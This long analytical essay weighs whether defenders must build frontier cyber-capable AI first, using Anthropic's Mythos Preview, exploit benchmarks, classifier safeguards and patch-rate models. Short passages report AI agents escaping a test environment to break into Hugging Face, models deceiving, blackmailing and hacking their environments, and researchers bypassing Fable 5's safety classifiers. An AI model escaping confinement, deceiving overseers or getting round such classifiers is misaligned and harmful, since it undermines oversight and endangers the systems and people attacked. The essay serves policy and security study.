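# Whether staying ahead of attackers requires building the dangerous AI one meant to deny

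## Denial, outmatching and the argument for building first

AI that can search software for flaws helps both those who repair software and those who break into it. Governments and companies can respond in two broad ways. *Denial* means keeping the capability out of attackers' hands. *Outmatching* means accepting that attackers will get it, and defending with AI that is stronger, earlier or more plentiful. Some leading AI companies and the United States government favour outmatching, usually combined with some denial, and cite it as a reason to build the most capable AI themselves before anyone hostile does. Critics reply that nobody can steal or copy a capability that does not exist yet, so whoever builds it first may create the danger they meant to guard against.

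The dispute covers biological weapons and great-power rivalry, but it has become most concrete in cybersecurity, where one software flaw can illustrate how the two policies differ.

### One flaw and two ways to defend against it

OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually good security, runs firewalls and other critical equipment. For 27 years its code contained a mistake that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Such a mistake is a *vulnerability*. An *exploit* is a working method of attacking through it, and a *patch* is the change that removes it. While the software's developers do not know about a vulnerability, it is a *zero-day vulnerability*, and nobody is working on a patch.

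Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had trained but not released, found the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement of 7 April, describes the model as a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers about the flaw, and they patched it. An attacker with the same model could have run the same search and kept the result secret.

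Anthropic practised both policies at once. As part of denial, it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it wanted safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs in place before it offered the public a comparable model. Denial is hard to sustain because outsiders can get a capability in several ways. They might steal a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the *open-weight model*. A rival without the weights can still train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called *distillation*.

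Denial can also shut out people with honest purposes. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with American models, it ran into their guardrails, and Anthropic's restrictions kept it from using Mythos. It used a Chinese model instead, as Bomey and Sabin reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (2026).

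Anthropic pursued outmatching by giving defenders access to Mythos Preview. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to search for vulnerabilities, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This access could give them a *head start*, the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of an equal one. Anthropic expected the head start to be short, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

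The head start or model strength a defender needs depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. For a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, the balance seems to favour defenders, since one patch protects every machine whose owner installs it. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call AI "often offense dominant" and point to critical infrastructure that can go unpatched for years because the equipment cannot stop running, the software's maker has closed, or other systems depend on the old version. Defenders of such infrastructure have to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, fares better in their account.

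### The premises

People who argue for building first seldom set out every step. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Attackers will obtain the capability anyway, whatever responsible developers do.
2. Only AI of at least equal capability defends against it.
3. Defenders who hold the capability first can use the time to protect themselves.
4. Building it does less harm than it prevents.

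The conclusion is that responsible actors must build it first.

The argument for building first assumes that attackers could get the capability on their own. If they couldn't, denial would be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest case that they will get it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself once there is enough data and computing power. If one company holds back, he says, others will build it "nearly as fast". That still leaves the timing open to dispute. Even if attackers were certain to get a capability eventually, they might get it a year sooner because a responsible developer went first, and the developer would be partly to blame for the danger during that year.

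The claim that defenders need AI equal to the attackers' assumes that other defenses are inadequate. Taking a vulnerable machine off the network also stops an attack, and if such measures were usually enough, defenders would not need to build the strongest models. Anthropic's evidence that older tools fall short includes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Mythos Preview found the flaw after automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

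A head start also protects people only if defenders find the flaws, write the patches and get them installed before attackers catch up. Anthropic wrote that securing the world's critical software might take years, but that it expected frontier models to advance substantially within months.

The argument also requires weighing harms, which its supporters mostly do by assertion. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War, told commanders that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", but he estimated neither risk (Hegseth, 2026). People seem to accept more risk when they are more afraid of losing. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues, who recount this episode, fear that officials in an AI race might accept a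 chance of disaster above ten per cent if the alternative were to fall behind.

### Early access or a permanent lead

"Building first" can refer to two different policies. The weaker one is to give defenders early access to a capability that is coming anyway. If several developers are within months of building a model like Mythos Preview, letting OpenBSD's maintainers use the first one before it goes on sale has little downside and helps them fix vulnerabilities. Someone who holds only this view has no particular reason to push the frontier further, because the policy only concerns who uses a model that already exists or soon will, and in what order. The argument does not apply when no attacker is close to having the capability.

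Under the strong version of the argument, defenders should always build more capable AI than attackers could have. This policy has no natural stopping point, because attackers may steal or copy today's best model, or train their own equivalent, and defenders then need a better one. Defenders must also guess the most that attackers could have, which is harder to know than what they have now.

Much of the public case shifts between the weak and strong versions without marking the change. Lending Mythos Preview to software maintainers fits the weak version well. But the same announcement also presents the new cyber capabilities as another reason for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which is much closer to the strong version. Hegseth's memorandum also mixes the two. It requires that American forces get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which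 is a demand for prompt access, but it also describes an "AI arms race" in which the military must keep its "overmatch".

### Two meanings of "dangerous"

An AI model can be dangerous because it would be useful to a malicious person, as Mythos Preview would be to anyone planning a computer break-in. It can also be dangerous because it is liable to escape its makers' control.

Amodei's January essay separates two dangers with a thought experiment in which a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in about 2027. It consists of 50 million minds, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If they do whatever anyone tells them, they are in effect mercenaries, and a national security adviser should worry about who hires them. If they have aims of their own, the adviser should worry about the geniuses themselves. AI researchers call this second danger *misalignment*, meaning that an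 AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Amodei calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", though he does not think it inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He lists behaviour that developers have already seen in their models, including deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software environments that the models work in.

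Keeping a model away from attackers does not protect against misalignment, because a misaligned model can do harm from the developer's own data centre. Building a hacking tool first allows time to patch vulnerabilities, but building a system that might escape its makers' control first means facing that problem before anyone has experience of it. Any comparison of the harm done by building with the harm prevented has to count both misuse by attackers and misalignment, and a model can pose a high risk of one and a low risk of the other.

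Misuse and loss of control sometimes overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a person who deliberately releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. That begins as misuse, but if the agent is good enough at surviving and spreading, nobody controls it afterwards, including the person who released it.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic has argued for building first more openly than most. In its April announcement, it reasoned that the abilities that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it invaluable for finding and fixing software flaws, and for writing new software with fewer of them, so defenders had to act at once. In a later essay, Amodei called Mythos Preview perhaps the clearest evidence so far of both the power and the risks of AI, with finance, critical infrastructure and national security all exposed.

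Anthropic's account of why it exists is a little different. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and call the company's decision to develop it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they argue, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. In this version, the rival is a careless competitor, and the benefit of being first is the chance to shape the technology and the industry's habits. The bet also depends on selling the product, because commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy.

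Anthropic (2026) made a similar argument in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, released on 24 February. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened. In June the Anthropic Institute repeated the point in *When AI Builds Itself*, writing that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious catch up.

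Amodei's own version is about states. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian governments would continue, and he could see no way to enforce a promise from them to stop. He proposed combining building with denial. Democracies should withhold chips and chip-making equipment from autocracies, which would slow them by a few years, and then "spend" that buffer on building more carefully while still finishing comfortably ahead. He conceded that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead. By September, that tension had led him to change his position somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still held that not building might place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he now asked the industry for *pacing*,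 which means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than is possible while continuing to use existing AI.

American officials have made the case with less hesitation. At an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the delegates that the future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and that "it will be won by building". Most of his speech was about jobs, industry and overregulation, and the late section on security was largely about denial. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the United States would guard its technology and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". Vance treated AI as dangerous in an adversary's hands, but he did not raise the possibility that it might escape its makers' control as a reason to go slower.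 Hegseth's memorandum, eleven months later, does mention alignment, but ranks it below speed. It also sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to place because it combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, and matches the policy to the opponent. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They recommend denial against terrorists and small rogue states, by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI services. To compete with other major powers, they want a strong domestic chip industry and the use of AI in the armed forces and the economy. They rely on deterrence to stop any major power from seeking sole dominance, because a state that tries should expect rivals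 to sabotage its project by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

So they accept a good part of the argument for building first. They dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. But they also reject a crash programme to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) before anyone else. They think China would not wait for the programme to succeed, and that the attempt would provoke the hostility it was supposed to make harmless.

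### The charge against it

Critics extend that last objection to the whole policy and say it produces the race and the spread it was meant to counter. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises governments that drop safety rules to get ahead of a rival. He argues that their lead is short because AI capabilities spread like other software, and he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The adversary then has the same dangerous capabilities, he argues, and both sides have fewer protections. Each government also treats the other's haste as a reason for its own. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*: steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so it responds in kind. Other critics direct the charge at AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence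 of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as affirming a "commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Another critic quoted the Anthropic Institute's warning about the least cautious actors and asked the company which actors it meant.

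## What a stronger model adds to attack and to defence

Attacking software and defending it involve different sets of tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview was much further ahead of earlier models at some of these tasks than at others. The premise that defenders need AI equal to the attackers' wrongly treats cyber capability as a single quantity.

### Who needs which job

Someone first has to find a flaw and prove it is real, since code that looks wrong is often harmless. The usual proof is a *proof of concept*, an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave. This seldom lets an attacker steal or control anything. To do that, the attacker needs an exploit, which may have to get past several layers of protection. The defender needs a patch, which everyone who runs the software has to install.

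| Job | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Needs one that works | Needs to find as many as possible |
| Proving it real | Finds out by attacking | Needs proof, or false alarms swamp the people who fix the code |
| Exploiting it | Needs this for nearly every attack | Can use it to rank flaws |
| Writing a patch | Does not need it | Needs it for every flaw |
| Installing the patch | Gains from every delay | Needs it on every machine |

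Attackers can sometimes skip the search for new flaws, because a published patch shows where the old flaw was and any machine without the patch is still open to attack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical report Anthropic published with the model's announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts worked. One exploit took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, so even if nobody finds a new flaw, a model that is good at this leaves defenders less time to install patches.

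### What Mythos Preview could do that earlier models could not

The clearest change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer.

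They also ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from one (a basic crash) to five (complete control over what the program does next). At the two lowest levels, Opus 4.6 produced at most about 275 crashes and Mythos Preview produced 595. The gap was wider at the higher levels. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten programs, all fully patched.

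Mythos Preview also needed less human help. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain machines, all without human intervention after the first request. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for such flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The model was less successful against Linux. After several thousand scans, it had not broken into the system's core from across a network, though it did chain two to four flaws to build attacks for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

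Academic tests published a few weeks later had similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so with the same supporting software, though one did so twice with a proprietary set-up. On ExploitGym, a broader collection of 898 flaws with a two-hour limit for each, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

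Anthropic ran its own models in these tests, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called an early version a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version did better on two simulated company networks, where the AI has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. It completed the first in six out of ten attempts and the second in three, and no model had completed both before. Nobody was defending these networks, and the AI started with a foothold inside.

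### Seven months ahead, at exploitation

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used all the public evidence to estimate how large the jump was. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against time. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

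Epoch also explained that some people had seen no jump because they compared other models with the weaker early version, or used tests so easy that every strong model scored near the maximum.

The index mostly measures offence, since nearly all its benchmarks test whether a model can break into something. The one explicitly defensive test, from Microsoft, requires a model to write rules that would detect an intrusion, and Epoch had a score on it only for the early version of Mythos Preview. We can therefore infer little from the seven months about how much better defenders could do their own work.

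Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had recorded. The numbers rose steeply when Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had also promised participants in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in usage credits, and suddenly spending that much on searching will uncover more flaws, perhaps even with the previous year's model. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that it was unclear how much better the new one was on a fixed budget. It thought the advantage was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

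Anthropic's crash test is some evidence that the stronger model is also better at finding bugs, since both models got the same number of runs. However, the test didn't control for the cost of each run.

### The curl result

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, runs in more than twenty billion places, including phones, cars and televisions. Its developers have tested its 176,000 lines of code about as thoroughly as anyone tests software. Several AI tools had already been through it, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes in under a year. When somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran a scan in May, the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described what happened next in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). His security team accepted one of the five, rated it low in severity, and judged another to be an ordinary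 bug. The other three were false positives. (Epoch counts all four rejected findings as false positives.)

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". He added that this was one body of code and that the model might do much better on other code. He also praised the report for describing about twenty lesser bugs well, with hardly any false alarms, which fits Epoch's view of where the improvement was.

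The next release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, including one that was 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes their discovery to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. A single scan with the strongest model had evidently missed many flaws that other people and tools could find.

### Could small models have found the same flaws?

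The most quoted challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and patching flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He isolated the function that contained each flaw, added some context about how the software used it, and asked each model to assess its security. The models had one attempt and no tools.

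All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text, typically parts of words). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model identified the whole chain of errors, another identified part of it, and a third, which had done well on FreeBSD, labelled the OpenBSD code robust. Fort called AI's security skill "jagged", meaning that a model's size and price are poor predictors of how well it will do on a particular task.

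Critics objected that he had done the hardest part for the models. One commenter in a forum thread, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compared the models' task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw" when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. None got either flaw fully right. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, several did much better, especially on the FreeBSD flaw.

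Semgrep's test is not directly comparable to Anthropic's either. Its models were given the right file from the start, a hint Mythos Preview did not have, but they had only eight tries each. Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and the 27-year-old flaw was the most serious thing it found. Giving Opus 4.6 the same thousand runs would settle the matter, but nobody has published the result of such a test. The closest test came from another security vendor, Vidoc Security, which had GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 work through the code in chunks. Vidoc concluded that the capabilities Anthropic had pointed to were already available in public models.

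The other objection to AISLE concerned false alarms. After Fort published, a reader gave one of Fort's small models the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, three times each. They found the flaw in the unpatched code in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in the patched code in 12 of 18 runs. That many false alarms would overwhelm the volunteers who maintain most open-source software.

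Fort accepted the point but drew the opposite conclusion. He sees the model as one part of a larger system that picks out suspicious code, checks each finding and discards the mistakes. He thinks the quality of that system matters more than the quality of the model, so cheap models can search everywhere. His company's record gives this view some support. Since mid-2025, the company has used various models to find more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. But it sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, and Fort's experiment didn't test it because he picked out the suspicious code by hand.

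Later figures from Semgrep support the same conclusion, though Semgrep has the same conflict of interest. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested 17 configurations on finding a common website flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Mythos ranked fifth for the share of its reports that were correct, but fifteenth for the share of known flaws it found (20 of 144). An open-weight model beat it on both measures. The ranking is rough because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which searches for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored Mythos's results by a different method. It is more telling that one OpenAI model found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best surrounding software as with the worst.

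None of this shows whether the small models can build working exploits. Fort asked them how they would attack FreeBSD, and they gave sensible answers, but nobody ran the attacks. He acknowledged that Mythos Preview stood apart in inventing a way past the last obstacle.

### What defenders gain from exploits

Anthropic argues that defenders need exploits too. If so, the seven-month jump helped defence as well as attack. A project that receives hundreds of reports has to decide which flaws to fix first, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and serious. In the FreeBSD case, Carlini and colleagues would have expected from reading the code that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. The model's working attack showed that the protection did not cover that piece of code. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found it useful that Mythos Preview could combine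 several minor flaws into one serious attack, because they could then see which minor flaws to fix.

But defenders often need much less than an exploit. Most of Anthropic's published examples are errors in how a program handles memory, and an automatic checker can confirm these as soon as the program misbehaves. Opus 4.6, which could hardly write exploits, sent Firefox 112 reports of such errors, all of them genuine. Exploits should help more with mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because these don't crash the program, so the checker has nothing to detect.

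Relying on exploits also carries a risk. As Semgrep pointed out, a team that fixes only the flaws its model can exploit will leave real ones in place. Next year's model may be able to exploit some of the Linux flaws that Mythos Preview found but could not exploit.

The same skill also weakens existing defences. Many protections work by making an attack so tedious that a human attacker gives up. Carlini and colleagues expect these to become considerably weaker against attackers with AI, which can get through tedious steps quickly. Protections that put up a hard barrier should last longer.

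### Can a developer remove one skill and keep the other?

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which Anthropic did not set out to train, to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They say the same improvements make the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. If so, a developer can't train the defensive ability without the offensive one. It can at best block some uses afterwards, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government quarrelled over how well that works.

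On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the government placed export controls on both, barring all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for all users.

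The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports the first claim with later tests, in which several less capable models identified the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

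Mowshowitz reported in *AI #173* (2026) that the government made Fable's return conditional on Anthropic fixing the problem. He thought this was impossible. He argued that a model that can write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code, so Anthropic could either let such requests through or take away much of Fable's ability to program.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mowshowitz was wrong that nobody could block the technique but right about the side effects, since Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

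In an account of Fable's safeguards written after the relaunch, Anthropic says the classifiers should allow debugging, analysing intrusions and patching flaws that someone has already identified. They should block writing exploits, even though professional security testers do this as part of their daily work. They should also block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If other models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to be able to find and fix it too, though in practice the classifiers still block many such requests.

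So the rule withholds what the strongest model adds from both attackers and ordinary defenders. The maintainer of a small project who uses Fable gets help with repairs, but its help with finding flaws is no better than what was already on the market. Defenders who want the withheld abilities need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos 5. This restricts who can use the skills without separating them within the model, so it depends on the company knowing who its users are and on nobody stealing the weights.

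Yet the two skills were still separate only a few months earlier. In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and the model's success rate at writing exploits unaided was close to zero. This gap arose without deliberate filtering. Until the next model closed it, defenders had a tool that was good at finding flaws but of little use for attack, at least to someone who couldn't guide it.

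### How much of the danger was also defence

Defenders probably get less than half of the benefit of a stronger model, though nobody has measured their share directly. Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to turn flaws into attacks, which defenders use mainly to confirm and rank the flaws they have found. This can help a lot when a project has thousands of reports and few people to read them, but it does little for a project like curl, whose team could check five claims in a few hours. Any gain in finding flaws helps both sides, but the best evidence for a large gain is hard to separate from the effect of the $100 million in credits. Anthropic says the model improved at patching but gives no figures, and Stenberg notes that the fixes AI tools propose are usually incomplete.

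The premise that defenders need equal capability therefore looks weak for the spring of 2026. Carlini and colleagues themselves advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with the models already on sale, which they thought could find many hundreds of vulnerabilities for companies and projects that had not yet tried them. The premise may get stronger as defenders fix the flaws that ordinary models can find, because a growing share of the remaining flaws will be ones that only a better model can find. An attacker with such a model could then find flaws that defenders using ordinary models would miss.

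## How a head start is turned into protection

How much protection a head start gives depends on how long attackers take to catch up and how fast people can repair software. In 2026, repairing flaws was much slower than finding them.

### Why the leader meets a danger first

The cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls quickly. Training a model to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this trend spreads dangerous capabilities and also lets the biggest spenders reach them first.

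In their model, hardware turns money into computation, and algorithms turn computation into performance. A developer that invests *i* dollars can buy *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, so the performance *p* of its AI is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which they call the *performance effect*.

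Suppose finding flaws in well-tested software takes a level of AI performance that nobody has reached. As efficiency improves, the company with the largest budget reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually a hobbyist. But the same improvements also help the leader, so by the time the hobbyist can find those flaws, the leader has more capable models. The lead grows if the leader also increases its spending faster than others, as the largest companies have done. It shrinks if, past some level of performance, better models are hardly more useful.

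Pilz and colleagues think leaders could use their lead for defence, for instance by finding vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even if performance is near a ceiling, a leader could run more copies of its model than an attacker could. But this may fail where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. The lead is also much smaller against an authoritarian state than against an individual, since the state may be able to train models close to the frontier.

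The model explains the order in which developers reach a capability. It doesn't show that the leader must move as fast as possible, because the biggest spender would still get there first if everyone slowed down.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

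Toner, who works on AI policy, argues against Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. A government can track the few computing clusters that can train the world's best model. But helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the computing power needed to reach that level keeps shrinking. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil put anyone with a large plot of land under suspicion.

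Defenders can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays attackers from catching up, or by forecasting better, which lets people start preparing sooner. Forecasting complicates the argument for building first, because a reliable forecast would give defenders time before anyone had built the dangerous model. But it would only support general precautions, such as persuading a water company to disconnect old control systems. It couldn't locate a specific vulnerability like the flaw in OpenBSD.

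Many of Toner's suggested uses of the buffer don't require AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a cybersecurity expert. She has heard people argue that a frontier model can defend against anything less advanced, and she thinks this can work "to some extent in some cases". She warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if a newly discovered technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

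### How long attackers take to catch up

AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best public estimate of the head start in cybersecurity. It measures how far open-weight models, which attackers can run without being monitored, trail the best closed ones. The gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

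AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the most similar score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before. On simulated company networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but AISI had fewer of these tests and gave them less weight. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

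AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also cautions that the estimate does not predict how soon these models will match a large jump like Mythos Preview. In its 2 June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months.

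### What is still exposed

We can combine the attackers' delay with the speed of repair in a simple model. Suppose defenders get a new AI model at time zero and use it to find a set of flaws, and attackers get an equal model after time *L*. Let *G*(*t*) be the share of those flaws that defenders have fixed by time *t*, counting a flaw as fixed only when users have installed the patch. When attackers catch up, the share still exposed is

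1 − *G*(*L*).

In this illustration, a fast group of defenders fixes half of its remaining flaws every 3 months, and a slow group does so every 12 months. These speeds are invented, but the delays in the table are the endpoints of AISI's old and new ranges.

| Share still exposed if attackers catch up after | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast group | 40% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
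| Slow group | 79% | 71% | 67% | 56% |

When the delay shrinks from 6–10 months to 4–7, the fast group's exposure rises from 10–25 per cent to 20–40 per cent. The slow group is badly exposed either way, and faster repair would help it much more than a slightly longer head start. Extending the lead from four months to seven would reduce its exposure by only about 12 percentage points, whereas repairing at the fast group's speed would reduce it by about 40 points, even with the shorter lead.

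The model treats all flaws as equally dangerous and ignores those that defenders failed to find. Even a small percentage left unfixed can be a large number of flaws. If the fast group found 1,000 flaws and had seven months to fix them, about 200 would still be open.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing has been the largest public attempt to use a head start in this way. Anthropic gave usage credits to the first 50 or so participants and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

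By 22 May the first participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity) in their software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and there the numbers dropped sharply between discovery and repair:

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected, of any severity | 23,019 |
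| Suspected and rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws with a patch | 75 |

So maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. Based on the share confirmed so far, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the suspected flaws to prove serious, and the 75 patched were about 2 per cent of that. The second percentage is closer to *G*(*t*), since a flaw that nobody has reported is still open to attack. Both percentages are too high in one respect, because they count patches that users may not have installed.

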